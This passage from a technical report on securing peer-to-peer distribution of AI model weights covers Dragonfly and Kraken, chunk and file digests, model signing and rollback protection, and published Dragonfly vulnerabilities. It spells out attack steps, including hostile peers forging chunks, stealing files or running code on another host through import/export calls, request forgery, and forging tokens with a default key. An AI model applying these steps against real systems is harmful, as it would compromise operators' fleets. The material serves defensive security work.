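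When the seed peer downloads from the origin, it computes a CRC32 for each chunk but has nothing to compare it with. Dragonfly's checksums therefore detect only accidental damage in transfers between peers.

Honest peers may send chunks without a checksum, so hosts can't simply reject any chunk that lacks one. According to comments in Dragonfly's storage code, the client skips the checksum when it links an existing file into its store, and leaves the calculation until another peer downloads the chunk. Damage during that first transfer would go unnoticed.

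In version 1.3.4, Dragonfly's client takes a chunk's position in the file from the neighbour's reply and passes it to the storage code, although it could calculate the position from the chunk number. Unless the function that writes to disk checks the position, a hostile neighbour could answer a request for chunk 7 with the position of chunk 900 and overwrite data that the host had already accepted. A host that checks chunks only on arrival could therefore still end up with an altered file, though nobody appears to have demonstrated this attack.

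### Whether anything checks the complete file

Comparing the finished file with an independent digest would catch all of these changes, but the storage code doesn't do this. When the last chunk is in place, it only updates its records to show that the download has finished. Another part of the client may do the check if the program that requested the file supplies a digest. Dragonfly's programming interface has a field for the digest, which accepts an MD5 or SHA-256 value, according to pkg.go.dev.

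Supplying a digest may not be enough to ensure that the client checks the file. A user of Dragonfly's older client reported on GitHub that they deliberately supplied a wrong MD5 digest, and the client rejected a file of about 10 KB but accepted one of about 14 MB without an error. This is a single report, and Dragonfly has since rewritten the client. An operator can repeat the test on the current client in a few minutes, using a file large enough to have several chunks.

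Software images are usually unpacked by a program outside Dragonfly, which compares each layer with the SHA-256 digest in the manifest, so a false layer is rejected before anything runs. That may be why a simple checksum between peers seemed sufficient when Dragonfly carried mainly images. If an operator downloads weights directly from a Hugging Face URL, no such program checks them, and the host may load whatever its peers sent.

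Until Dragonfly has a stronger check, the operator can have each host compute the SHA-256 digests of the files before loading them. For a model of 13 files of 10 GB each, 13 cores can do this in about 5 seconds at 2 GB per second per core, if the disk can keep up.

If a file fails the check, the operator must delete it from Dragonfly's store before trying again. The client reuses any chunk it has recorded as finished, so a second download would return the same false data. Other hosts may have copied the chunk in the meantime, and the operator must delete those copies too.

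A better solution would be to give every host a trusted list of digests at the start. With 64 MiB chunks, the list for a 130 GB model has 1,938 entries and takes up 62 kB. The host would compare each chunk's digest with the list entry for that chunk number and ignore the digest supplied by the neighbour. It would also calculate the chunk's position itself.

### Kraken's chunks

Kraken also appears to use CRC32 for its chunks, but as in BitTorrent, a host first receives a description of the file that includes a checksum for every chunk. This description appears to come from the origin by way of the coordinator, so the peer that sends a chunk doesn't choose the checksum that the chunk must match.

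Checking a chunk against the CRC32 in the coordinator's description is only slightly safer than accepting the sender's own checksum. A hostile peer can read the expected value in the same description and adjust four bytes of a false chunk to match it. Using SHA-256 digests instead would protect against hostile peers, though an intruder on the coordinator could still replace the description.

Kraken identifies each complete file by a strong digest, SHA-256. A program that unpacks the file as an image layer will check it against that digest. An operator who uses Kraken for weights should find out whether the agent makes the same check before it announces itself as a seeder. If it doesn't, hosts may spread a false chunk through the fleet while the first of them are still unpacking the file. Even if it does, a digest of the whole file can't show which chunk was false, so the host has to download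 the file again. Following Uber's advice to keep files under 10 GB limits the size of that download.

### What a peer can do with chunks that fail

Strong digests stop a host from loading false chunks, but a hostile peer can still waste its time. Suppose that a fraction *p* of the chunks a host receives are false, and that it requests each of them again from a randomly chosen neighbour. For a file of size *F*, it downloads

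*F* / (1 − *p*)

in total. If one of its ten neighbours sends only false chunks, the host downloads 144 GB to get a 130 GB model, which takes 48 seconds longer at 0.3 GB per second. If five of the ten do so, it downloads 260 GB and needs twice the normal time.

This is only a minor problem, and a host can reduce it by not asking the same neighbour twice for a chunk that failed the check. If the host had only a digest of the whole file, a single false chunk would force it to download all 130 GB again, which is as much extra data as five hostile neighbours cause here.

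A peer can also delay a download without sending false data, by announcing chunks that it never delivers or by delivering them very slowly. Digest checks don't catch this, so a host can detect it only from the timing. Dragonfly's client gives up on a chunk after a set time, but until then the transfer occupies one of the client's 32 parallel downloads.

### Finding and excluding the sender

In Dragonfly and Kraken, each chunk comes from a single neighbour, so the host knows who sent a chunk that fails its check. This is harder in version 1 of BitTorrent, where clients request a 4 MiB piece as 256 blocks, possibly from several peers, and the hash covers only the whole piece. If the check fails, any peer that contributed could be at fault. Some clients keep the suspect blocks and compare them with a good copy later. Version 2 can check each block, so a client can tell which peer sent a bad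 one.

A chunk can fail its check even if the sender is honest. The sender's disk may be faulty or, without mutual TLS, an attacker on the network may have altered the chunk in transit. The receiver may also be at fault. If chunks from many neighbours fail only on one host, that host's memory or disk is the more likely cause.

A host can reasonably disconnect a neighbour after a few failures. With a limit of three, a hostile peer can waste at most 12 MiB on each host, or about 2.5 GB across a fleet of 200. Hosts need to report failures to the coordinator to protect others that haven't connected to the peer yet.

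The coordinator can't trust every report. If one complaint were enough to exclude a peer, an intruder on a single host could accuse the other 199 and stop the distribution. Requiring complaints from several hosts makes this harder, but it gives a hostile peer more time before it is excluded. The coordinator could instead request a chunk from the accused peer and check it, but a careful attacker would send good chunks to the coordinator and false ones to selected hosts.

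Reports from Dragonfly's clients can help the scheduler exclude a host that is slow or sends damaged data. They don't reveal a host that sends false chunks with matching checksums, because those transfers count as successes.

The client stores with each chunk the ID of the neighbour that supplied it, so investigators can trace a false chunk after an operator discovers it. They look up which neighbour it came from, check that neighbour's record, and continue until they reach the host where the chunk first appeared. They should copy the records early, because the client deletes them along with the file. An intruder can also falsify the record on a compromised host, so the trail may lead one step past that host to an honest one that the intruder has named as the source.

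## Where the trusted digest comes from

If an intruder supplies both altered weights and matching digests, every chunk passes its check and the host loads the altered model. Checking chunks therefore protects a fleet only if the digests reach each host by a route the intruder doesn't control. That route begins when someone decides which model the hosts should run, usually referring to it by name.

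### From a name to a chunk

Suppose an operator configures 200 hosts to run "chat-model:v8". Each host looks up the digest of that model's manifest and fetches the manifest, which lists a digest for every file. The host then needs a list of chunk digests for each file, so that it can compare each chunk's digest with the one in the list.

| Link | Who could alter it |
|---|---|
| Name to manifest digest | Anyone who can publish under that name, or write to the storage that holds the names |
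| Manifest to file digests | Nobody, if the host already has the manifest's digest |
| File to chunk digests | Whoever supplies the list, unless the manifest covers it |
| Chunk digest to chunk | The sender, but only if the hash function is weak |

A host that knows the manifest's digest can accept the manifest from any peer. The host can't verify the list of chunk digests from file digests alone until the download is complete, so the manifest has to include the list or a digest of it.

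Someone decides which bytes are version 8 of a model, and the host has to trust a record of that decision. The host can't confirm by calculation that a name belongs to a digest, because nothing in the bytes makes them version 8.

### Names that can move

In Kraken, the trusted digest comes from the build-index, which stores each name, or tag, as a file backed by a storage service such as S3. Uber's *kraken* (2025) allows existing tags to be changed. An intruder who can upload images or write to that storage could therefore point "v8" at altered weights, and every later check would pass.

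Legitimate tag changes can also go wrong. Uber warns that Kraken probably won't copy a changed tag to other clusters, which could leave one of them on the old model indefinitely. Uber advises using a new tag for every version, which avoids this problem, but Kraken doesn't enforce it. Configuring the hosts with the digest itself is safer. Ordinary image registries accept a digest in place of a tag, and Kraken's agent imitates such a registry.

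Dragonfly lets an operator pin a revision, a particular version of a model on Hugging Face or ModelScope. CNCF's examples include a version name, "v2.0", and a string that looks like a commit identifier. In Git, the version control system behind Hugging Face's repositories, a version name is a label that the owner can move, while a commit identifier is a hash of the contents, as Chainguard explains. Someone who steals the owner's account can therefore replace the files behind "v2.0" but can't easily put different files behind an existing commit.

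Pinning a commit only selects the version that Hugging Face sends, so the host must still check what arrives. Hugging Face's repositories hold a small pointer for each large file, which contains the file's SHA-256 digest, but the download steps that CNCF describes don't include a comparison with it. A peer could still send false chunks of a correctly pinned revision. The operator can read the digests from the pointers once and give them to every host, so that each host can check its downloads.

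Dragonfly peers may also continue to supply old files after the owner moves a name such as "v2.0", because the default task ID depends on the file's URL, which can stay the same. The documented inputs to the task ID don't include the revision option either. If the client ignores that option, a host that requests one revision could receive another from its peers. Downloading two revisions of a small file would show whether this happens on a given installation.

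The model that a name refers to can even change between approval and download. According to Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, a cluster may look up a name when it approves a new program, while the program downloads the model later. For KServe, a widely used platform for serving models, he proposes that the operator write the expected digest into the service's configuration and that the download step refuse anything that doesn't match. This assumes that intruders can't edit the configuration. In a peer-to-peer fleet, it also gives all 200 hosts the same digest, so they don't look up the name separately.

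### Signing the manifest

A host that already has the signer's public key can accept a new, digitally signed manifest from anyone, including a hostile coordinator. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) has a standard for this called OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), described in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025).

1. The signer computes a digest of every file in the model, including the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens.
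2. The signer lists the file paths and digests in a manifest and signs the manifest with a private key.
3. The manifest and signature travel in a separate file, so the model's own files don't change.
4. The host checks the signature against a public key or identity that the operator has configured.
5. The host computes the digests of its own files and compares them with the manifest. It loads the model only if they all match.

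The host must also reject a model that has no signature, because an intruder who can alter the files can usually delete the signature as well. Kliukovkin's proposal blocks startup after any failure of the check, even a crash of the checking program. Kliukovkin considers it acceptable that an intruder can exploit this rule to keep a model from starting.

The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, recommends signing a model as early as possible. Its *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) says that an insider could alter a model between the end of training and publication, and advises signing at both points. Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed every model just before publishing it in its NGC catalogue, according to the company's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. A signature made at that stage can't reveal earlier tampering.

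The simplest option is to keep the private key in a file on the signing machine, but anyone who copies the file can sign altered weights until the hosts stop accepting that key. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the standard's reference tool, also supports hardware devices that hold the key and sign on request. An intruder on the signing machine could still use the device to sign altered weights, but couldn't copy the key.

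Sigstore, an open-source signing project, uses temporary keys instead of long-lived ones. The signer creates a key pair and logs in with an existing account, which may belong to a person or an automated build system. A certificate authority issues a short-lived certificate that ties the account to the key. The signer signs once and discards the private key, and a public log called Rekor records the digest, signature and certificate.

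A thief would then target the account. Sigstore's *Threat Model* recommends two-factor login and regular monitoring of the log for signatures that the account's owner didn't make. The log can't prevent a false signature, and somebody has to check it to find one. Outsiders can also see in the log which account signed something and when. A company that wants to hide this before a release can run a private copy of Sigstore. An operator that releases a few models a month is probably better off keeping the signing key in a hardware device, because the hosts then need only one public key. The operator should install that public key with each host's operating system, so that hosts never get it from a peer.

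OMS could also solve the problem of the chunk list. Its reference tool can compute digests for parts of files, called shards. If the shards match Dragonfly's chunks, the signed manifest contains the digest of every chunk, though Dragonfly's client would need new code to use it.

Publishers have adopted signing faster than operators have adopted checking. OpenSSF lists Google's Kaggle and NVIDIA's catalogue among the model libraries that have integrated OMS. However, the October 2025 release of the reference tool was still labelled "alpha", and Red Hat's *Release Notes* list model signing as a technology preview in version 1.3.2 of its signing product. In July 2026 Kliukovkin reported that operators still had to arrange their own checks on downloads, and KServe had not yet accepted his proposal.

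### Old versions with valid signatures

Suppose version 7 of a model has a serious flaw and the operator replaces it with version 8. The signature on version 7 remains valid. In a rollback attack, an intruder offers hosts the old manifest and weights, which pass all the checks described above. In a Dragonfly fleet, the intruder doesn't need to have saved a copy, because peers may keep version 7 for 30 days after its last use.

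Sigstore's short-lived certificates don't help here, because the host checks that the log recorded the signature while the certificate was valid, and that remains true after the certificate expires. An intruder can also substitute a different model signed by the same account, so Kliukovkin wants hosts to check the model's name and version as well as the signer.

The Update Framework, or TUF, is a specification for secure software updates that deals with rollback directly. The Update Framework divides the work among four signing roles, each with its own keys:

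- The root role signs a list of the keys that hosts should accept for every role.
- The targets role signs the names, sizes and digests of the files.
- The snapshot role signs the current version number of the targets list.
- The timestamp role signs the digest and version number of the current snapshot file. An automated process renews this signature often.

A host starts with a root file that the operator installed. It downloads the timestamp file, then the snapshot file, then the targets list. At each stage it checks the signatures, rejects any version number lower than the last one it accepted, and rejects any file past its expiry date. It downloads the model only after these checks pass, then compares the model's digest with the one in the targets list. Any peer can pass on the signed files, because the host trusts the signatures rather than the sender.

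A host that has already seen the files for version 8 will reject those for version 7. A newly installed host has no record of earlier versions, so it depends on the expiry date. If timestamp files are valid for one day, an intruder can give the new host the last one that referred to version 7, but only within a day of when it was signed. After that the host refuses to proceed. The host's clock has to be right, since an intruder who can set it back can make an expired file look current. Many programs on a cluster start each time with an empty disk and behave like new hosts, so the operator should keep the last accepted version numbers in storage that survives a restart.

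The timestamp key has to be kept on a connected machine, where it is most exposed to theft. With that key alone, a thief can keep offering old files to new hosts until the snapshot file expires, but can't approve altered weights. The targets and root keys stay offline, and the operator can require several of them, such as two out of three, for a valid signature. To return to version 7 on purpose, the operator signs a new targets list that has a higher version number and lists the old files.

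Expiry makes the fleet depend on regular signing. In this example, hosts refuse every update if automated signing fails for more than a day. Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?* calls regular re-signing the most controversial part of TUF and describes the threat it addresses as pretty narrow. The threat does seem narrow when the fleet's operator sends each host the exact digest to load, because an old signed model would not match that digest. TUF is more useful when hosts look for the latest version themselves, or when they belong to several organisations.

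### What a valid signature doesn't cover

A signature does not hide the weights, and TUF's specification explicitly excludes secrecy from its goals. If the operator encrypts the model, they can sign the encrypted files or the decrypted weights. Peers can check a signature over the encrypted files without the decryption key. A signature over the decrypted weights also detects changes made during decryption. Kliukovkin leaves the choice open, and an operator could sign both.

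A signature doesn't show how the model was trained, either. If someone plants a backdoor through the training data, the developer will unknowingly sign the compromised weights. CoSAI suggests that developers also sign statements about the data and process they used, so that investigators can trace a problem later. But these statements record what the developer believes, and *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that there is still no efficient way to cryptographically tie training data to a finished model.

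Signing only the weights leaves out other files that affect the model's behaviour, such as the template that formats users' messages for the model. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that changes such files after signing. The attack fails if the signature covers the whole package and the host checks that signature when it runs the model, but the public model libraries rarely do this.

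The signed file may also differ from the one that runs. Operators often quantize a model (store its weights in fewer bits), and an outside party may do the conversion. That party's signature doesn't rule out a backdoor in the result. An operator could check by repeating the conversion and comparing the output, but Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, found that none of 198 popular repositories of quantized models recorded the software environment needed for an exact repeat. For four repositories that published their other inputs, they could not reproduce any of the main 4-bit files from the published information alone. After they worked out two missing settings, seven of eight files matched exactly on one type of processor and five of eight on another. An operator who quantizes a model in-house can avoid the problem by signing the quantized files.

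### Between verification and loading

If a host checks a file on disk and loads it later, the file may have changed in between. Kliukovkin gives the example of a program that shares a storage volume with the model server and changes the files after the check. In a peer-to-peer fleet, the distribution client can write to the files it has stored, so an intruder who exploits a flaw in the client could also change them. If the host keeps the model on disk, weeks may pass between the check and a later load. In KServe, the download step doesn't run again when only the model server restarts, so the server would reload the files without checking them again.

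A read-only view of the files prevents the model server from changing them, but other programs may still have write access. CoSAI advises checking the files immediately before loading. It is better still to compute the digests as the bytes enter memory and to start answering users only when all the files match. The program must use the same in-memory copy it checked. Some programs map a file into memory instead of copying it, and the operating system may then reread parts of it from disk after the check.

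How much time hashing adds depends on when the host does it. Kliukovkin downloaded 140 GB in about 37 minutes, and hashing the data during the download added less than 0.1%. A separate check afterwards added 53%, because the host had to read the whole file from disk again. Loading the weights requires that read anyway, so hashing them then adds processor time but no extra disk read. His downloads ran at only about 63 MB per second, and a single core can easily hash at that rate. At 25 GB per second, hashing would need about 13 cores.

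Linux also has a feature, fs-verity, that makes a file permanently read-only and checks each block against a hash tree whenever a program reads it from disk. The model server still has to compare the root of that tree with a trusted value, because an intruder could replace the file with another that has its own valid tree. An intruder with full control of the host can bypass these checks by changing the weights in memory or replacing the program that checks them.

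## Flaws found in the distribution software

An intruder who fully controls a host can bypass every check on its weights, and a flaw in the distribution client can give that control to someone on another host. The client accepts connections from the rest of the fleet, so the operator's firewall has to allow them. The client also writes the data it receives to disk. If the sender can influence where it is written, the data may end up in a location the host runs programs from.

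The hosts usually run the same client, so the intruder can repeat the attack from each host they take over. In Kraken's random graph, with ten neighbours per host, about three rounds of attacks would cover a fleet of 200. Mutual TLS would not slow this down, because every compromised host already has a valid certificate.

### The 2023 audit

Much of what is publicly known about security flaws in Dragonfly comes from the Trail of Bits audit. Płatek and Alws spent four engineer-weeks on it, from 10 to 21 July 2023, with full access to the source code. They ran two tools that search code for known kinds of error, sent random data to the client's network interface, and read the parts of the client, scheduler and manager that other machines can reach.

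The reviewers reported 19 findings and rated five high in severity, one medium, four low and five informational. They did not have time to determine the severity of the other four. Nine of the 19 were failures to validate data. Three of the high-severity findings concern certificates, MD5 and unencrypted transfers of very small files. The other two are flaws that let an attacker reach files and services on other machines.

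The auditors rated Dragonfly's access controls "weak", the lowest mark they gave to any part of the code. They could not work out whom the software was supposed to trust. Among other things, they asked the developers whether a peer should be able to reach another peer's whole file system.

The count of nineteen flaws is a minimum, because Płatek and Alws did not review the configuration of the components or the cryptography, and they looked only briefly at how the manager logs users in. They also left out the example deployments, which many operators presumably copy. Dragonfly acknowledged in its account of the audit that the project was too large to review completely in the time available.

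### Reading and writing another host's files

Dragonfly's older client had an import function that copied a file from a given path on the host into the client's store, where peers could download it. An export function copied a file from the store to a given path. Both are reasonable for a program on the same host to use, but the client also accepted these calls from other peers and did not restrict the paths.

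An intruder on host A could steal a file from host B in two steps:

1. A tells B to import the file into its store.
2. A downloads the file from B like any other.

Running a program on B took a little longer:

1. A puts a hostile program into the peer-to-peer network, and B downloads a copy.
2. A tells B to export that copy over the file that contains B's own Dragonfly client.
3. B runs the hostile program the next time the client restarts.

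The intruder could read any file that the client's account on B could read. That might include B's private key for mutual TLS, its access token for the origin, and weights that someone had copied to the disk without using Dragonfly. An intruder who could write files might also alter weights after B had checked them, or replace the program that checks them.

The damage depends on how much of the host the client can reach. In its January 2025 assessment, CNCF asked why Dragonfly needed certain host directories inside its containers, and why it let programs in those containers gain extra privileges by default. Both settings would make a flaw like this one worse.

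Płatek and Alws rated the flaw high in severity and low in difficulty. It received a public identifier two years later, according to GitLab's *CVE-2025-59352* (2025). The Spanish cybersecurity institute's entry, INCIBE's *CVE-2025-59352* (2025), scores it 6.9 (medium) under version 4.0 of the standard scoring system and 9.8 (critical) under version 3. An operator who fixes only flaws rated high or above would therefore skip this one if their scanner uses the version 4.0 score, although the higher score is the better guide for a fleet with private weights.

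Dragonfly has since replaced this client with one written in Rust, introduced in version 2.2.0, which was announced in January 2025. The announcement lists memory safety as a benefit (Dragonfly, 2025), but that is weak evidence that the file flaw is gone. The older client was written in Go, which is also memory-safe, and the flaw came from a decision about who may specify a file path.

The new client's chunk requests are better evidence because they have no field for a path. An intruder therefore can't use them to name a file, provided the client checks the task ID before building a file name from it. Port 4000 receives the other requests from peers, so operators checking whether the flaw remains should test that port first.

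### Requests sent from someone else's machine

In server-side request forgery, an attacker makes a server send a request to a place the attacker can't reach. This is useful inside a data centre because many internal services answer any machine on the right network. Płatek and Alws found three ways to do it with Dragonfly:

- A user could ask the manager to load a file in advance from an address of the user's choice, and the manager hardly checked the address.
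- A peer could ask another peer to fetch any address.
- Dragonfly's components followed redirects, so a server run by the attacker could answer a request by pointing to an internal service.

The second route matters most for private weights. If a careful operator lets only the seed peers reach the origin, an intruder on an ordinary host could try to make a seed peer fetch things for them. Cloud machines are also exposed because many providers run a metadata service at a fixed local address that can give temporary credentials to programs on the machine.

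The auditors rated this high. NVD's *CVE-2025-59346 Detail* gives it 5.5, or medium.

### The fixes of August 2023

On 18 August 2023 Płatek and Alws reviewed the developers' changes. They counted 11 findings as resolved, five as partly resolved and three as unresolved. Most of the 11 needed only small repairs, such as correcting a log message or checking for an error. Several of the other changes blocked the example in the report but left the underlying fault in place.

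In response to the file flaw, the developers changed export so that it no longer overwrites existing files. This stops an intruder from replacing the client's own program, but the intruder could still read any file and create new ones. Creating a file can be enough to run the intruder's code, because operating systems automatically run scripts in certain directories. The developers said they would later add a list of permitted files.

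A fix made the manager check the addresses it connects to, which closed one of the three routes to request forgery. The routes through peers and redirects stayed open.

The audit also found that the manager accepted job commands, such as preloading a file, from anyone who could reach it. The developers added a second interface that requires a token but left the original unchanged.

The three unresolved findings are the certificate flaw, the use of MD5, and a possible mismatch in the scheduler's graph of parents and children. If two parts of the scheduler change the graph at the same moment, a parent may list a child that doesn't list the parent. The developers put a lock on each host's entry, but this doesn't prevent the mismatch because it arises between two entries. Nobody has established whether an attacker could exploit it.

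### Fixed in which version?

The advisories of 17 September 2025 list these flaws as fixed in version 2.1.0, which doesn't match the auditors' review. Fixes made between the review and the release can't explain the mismatch, because the release came first. Dragonfly (2023) had announced version 2.1.0 by 7 August, 11 days before the review.

NewReleases' *github dragonflyoss/dragonfly v2.1.1* lists the changes in the following version, including the manager's new address check and the attempted certificate fix that the auditors rejected. It does not list the partial fix for the file flaw. That fix is number 2637, and the highest number on the list is 2635. Because GitHub numbers proposed changes in order, the fix almost certainly came out in a later version.

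| Flaw | State at the review | Fixed version in the 2025 advisory | First release known to contain a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| File access (CVE-2025-59352) | Peers could still read and create files | 2.1.0 | Unclear, but after 2.1.1 |
| Request forgery (CVE-2025-59346) | Two of three routes open | 2.1.0 | 2.1.1, for one route |
| Job interface (CVE-2025-59345) | Old interface open | 2.1.0 | 2.4.1, for the old interface |

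Other databases list different versions. The security company Snyk (2025) lists the request-forgery flaw as affecting versions below 2.1.1, which fits the list of changes. For the job interface, OSV's *CVE-2025-59345* (2025) gives 2.1.0 under the project's current repository and 2.1.10 under its former one.

The dates show that 2.1.0 was released too early to have fixed all the flaws. They don't show whether a later release fixed the rest, and the 2.1 series ran to at least 2.1.67. Finding out would require reading the code or running a test for each flaw in each release.

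The error matters because many operators look for flaws by checking the versions they run against an advisory database. A fleet on 2.1.0 passes this check for all these flaws, including the certificate and MD5 flaws, whose advisories give the same version number. Operators still running any 2.1 release should assume the flaws are present.

### The job interface, a second time

GCVE's *GHSA-J8HF-CP34-G4J7* (2026) reproduces an advisory of 22 January 2026 which reports, with direct evidence from the code, that version 2.4.0 still accepted job commands without a login. The 2023 audit had described this job interface, and the September 2025 advisory had listed it as fixed. The earlier advisory may give 2.1.0 as the fixed version because that version introduced access tokens, which the new job interface uses.

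The person who reported the flaw installed Dragonfly from its standard package and could list, create, read, change and delete jobs through the manager without logging in. The same manager rejected requests about clusters sent without a login, so the login system worked, but nobody had connected it to the job interface. A comment in the code listed that connection as still to be done.

The jobs include the addresses of files that the operator loads in advance, so an intruder who reads the list may learn which models the fleet is about to run and where they are stored. By default, the intruder can also work out the task ID from an address alone and request the chunks from peers.

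Anyone who can create jobs could use them to push genuine models out of a seed peer's store. About 70 junk files of 130 GB each would fill the peer's 10 TB disk to the point where it starts deleting files. This would take a while because the manager limits how fast anyone can create jobs. The next hosts to need the deleted models would have to wait for the origin to send them.

The severity rating of this missing login has risen with each report. The auditors left it undetermined in 2023, the 2025 advisory gave it 7.7, and GitLab's *CVE-2026-24124* (2026) gives 9.8 for the same interface. The 9.8 score assumes that an attacker gains complete control, so it seems too high for a flaw that gives control only of jobs. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2026-24124* repeats an assessment by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, that there was no known exploitation but that attackers could automate it.

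Version 2.4.1 fixes the flaw. The advisory first suggests limiting network access to the manager until then, but later states that there is no effective workaround. A firewall would probably still help. In the advisory's test installation, the manager listens on two ports, and the job interface uses 8080. If clients need only the other port, the operator can block all ordinary hosts from reaching 8080.

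### The console's default key

The login check added in version 2.4.1 relies on tokens signed with the console's key. If an operator has left that key at its published default, an intruder could forge a token and still use the job interface, along with the rest of the console.

Dragonfly had trouble with this key before. According to stack.watch's *Linux Foundation Dragonfly*, earlier versions had the fixed key "Secret Key" written into the code. Anyone who knew it could do whatever an administrator could. Version 2.0.9 addressed this in March 2023, and Dragonfly (2023) lists the key's default value among that release's breaking changes. The public advisory followed 18 months later. Operators can now choose the key, but those who keep the publicly known default are no better protected than they would be with a fixed key.

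Changing the key after an intrusion should invalidate forged login tokens, which otherwise last two days by default. But an intruder with administrator's rights could also have created personal access tokens, which are long-lived credentials for programs. These would probably survive the change because the manager checks them against its database, so the operator also has to find and delete them. CNCF's reviewers suggested that Dragonfly keep a record of who created each token, which would make this easier. Since version 2.3.0, operators can at least limit what each token allows (Dragonfly, 2025).

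### A scheduler that connected to any address

The most recent of these flaws is in the scheduler, which until mid-2026 connected to whatever address and port a host supplied without checking that they belonged to that host. The scheduler makes this connection to copy a file of 128 bytes or less from the first host that reports having it. It keeps the copy and sends it directly to any peer that asks, which saves the peer a separate download.

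An attacker could register as a peer, give the address of an internal service, and report a finished download. The scheduler would contact the service, store the reply as if it were the file, and send it to the next peer that requested the file. PT Security's *PT-2026-56058* (2026) reproduces the advisory for this flaw, CVE-2026-54637, including a test in which the scheduler's download function fetched a 31-byte secret from a service reachable only from the same machine. The test called the function directly, and the claim that a remote attacker can trigger it is based on reading the code.

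By default, the scheduler accepted connections from any machine that could reach it, so an attacker needed no credentials. Certificates were the only authentication it supported. If the operator set them up for mutual TLS, only machines in the fleet could connect, but an intruder on any one of them could still attack the scheduler.

GitLab's *CVE-2026-54637* (2026) rates the flaw 5.3, or medium, which seems right. The flaw doesn't let an attacker run code, and it is useless for stealing weights, since a 130 GB model would take about a billion requests at 128 bytes each. A password or a 32-byte decryption key would fit in one reply, but the scheduler requests a path that begins with "download" and contains the task ID, and most services would answer that with an error. An attacker also can't use the flaw to reach ports below 1024, which rules out a metadata service on port 80. An attacker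 could more realistically use it to map the internal network by seeing which addresses respond.

It is more worrying that reviews missed this flaw. The 2023 audit quoted this function twice, once because it might crash and once because it always used unencrypted HTTP, but did not mention the address. The developers then added an address check to the manager but not to the scheduler.

The list for version 2.1.1 includes the option to use HTTPS for these small files, which the auditors had accepted as a fix. But the code that PT Security quotes from version 2.4.4-rc.2 has "http" hardcoded in the address again, so a later change seems to have undone the fix. An operator who had switched these transfers to HTTPS would have had no reason to check them again.

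The advisory proposes using the manager's address check in the scheduler too. The check rejects addresses that lead back to the scheduler's own machine or to cloud metadata services, but it accepts the private address ranges that data centres normally use. Płatek and Alws described it in 2023 as also rejecting private addresses, so either the developers relaxed it or the description was wrong. The scheduler can't block private addresses, because its peers have them. It could instead compare the address a host supplies with the one the host connects from, as the auditors recommended for certificates.

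GitLab lists version 2.4.4-rc.3 as the first with a fix. CNCF's *Dragonfly v2.5.0 is released* (2026) appeared on 30 June, a week before the advisory. Version 2.5.0 is outside the affected range by its number, but after the errors over 2.1.0, it would be sensible to test this.

### When a coordinator falls

Peers act on what Dragonfly's manager and scheduler send them, and these two coordinators account for most of its flaws that an attacker could exploit without joining the peer network. CNCF's reviewers called the design well thought out but "brittle", because a compromise of one component can affect the others.

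The main example concerns the digests that tell a client which content to retrieve. Only the encrypted connection protects these digests in transit. Because the manager doesn't sign the information it sends out, nobody can tell which component introduced a wrong digest.

The reviewers also asked for a second audit. The case for one is stronger now because Dragonfly has replaced the client that the first one covered, and both flaws published in 2026 were in code that the first auditors examined.

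### Kraken

Much of Dragonfly's record of published flaws exists because CNCF paid two people to review it for two weeks. The September 2025 advisories describe flaws they found. A short or empty list of published flaws in Kraken would not show that it is safer than Dragonfly. Kraken operators should find out whether anyone independent has reviewed it, and which version they reviewed.

Without such a review, operators can use Dragonfly's flaws to decide what to test. Kraken's agent also runs on every host, accepts connections from peers and writes to disk. It identifies files by digest, which gives a peer less opportunity to specify a file path, provided the agent rejects anything that isn't a well-formed digest. The coordinator is also worth testing because it gives out the addresses that hosts announce. An operator can announce a file from one test machine using the address of another.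 If the second address appears in the peer lists that other hosts receive, an intruder could direct part of the fleet's connections at a machine that never joined.

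## Sending weights directly from one GPU to another

Dragonfly and Kraken move files, so a receiving host still has to read the weights from disk, convert them and copy them into the memory of its GPUs, the processors that run the model. With a newer method, a starting host finds a machine that already runs the same model and copies the weights directly from that machine's GPU memory into its own GPU memory. LMSYS's *Let Tensors Fly* (2025) reports that this feature in the model-serving software SGLang cut the loading time of DeepSeek-R1 from several minutes to seconds and saved about 600 GB of disk space or ordinary memory.

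The method also bypasses most of the protections for files. GPU memory holds decrypted weights, so encrypting the model's files doesn't protect this copy. The host that is starting up never opens the signed file or presents a credential to the origin. The method's security therefore depends on whatever protects the transfer itself.

### One transfer, step by step

These systems mostly use RDMA (remote direct memory access), which lets one machine's network card read or write another machine's memory. Suppose host A is serving a model and host B is starting up.

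1. A registers its weights, which means telling its network card which regions of GPU memory other machines may access. The card issues a remote key, or rkey, for each region.
2. B finds A through a coordinator and obtains the address and rkey of each region. This exchange uses an ordinary network connection.
3. B's card sends read requests, each with an address and an rkey. A's card checks them and returns the data straight from GPU memory. A's own software takes no part, so A can keep answering users.
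4. B rearranges or converts the weights if its layout differs from A's.

Registration can be slow because a large model has tens of thousands of tensors (arrays of weights). NVIDIA's *ModelExpress* describes the company's software for this job, which registers each tensor separately by default. An optional setting places all the weights in one range of addresses and registers them in a single call.

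SGLang handles the exchange in step 2 with an HTTP request from B to A. Several other systems use NIXL, NVIDIA's open-source library for moving data between machines. According to NVIDIA, NIXL can exchange the addresses and keys over a direct connection or through a shared database.

Step 4 is the hardest to program. In *Large-Scale Sharded Weight Transfer with Ray Direct Transport (RDT) in vLLM*, Hao, Hegde and colleagues (2026) list what vLLM, another widely used serving program, does to a published model as it loads. vLLM joins some tensors, reshapes them, selects the part that each GPU needs, and may then quantize and pad the result. The details vary with the model and the hardware. To avoid writing rules for every case, Hao and colleagues run vLLM's loader once on a dummy tensor that has a shape but no data, and record each operation.

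When ModelExpress starts a new host, it avoids converting weights between layouts by having the host copy only from peers with the same identifier. It computes this identifier from the model and the settings that determine the layout.

### The 2026 systems and their times

Developers use direct transfer to start new hosts and to update weights during reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, one group of machines generates answers with the current model, a program scores them, and a second group (the trainer) adjusts the weights. The trainer then has to send the new weights to the first group, often after every step.

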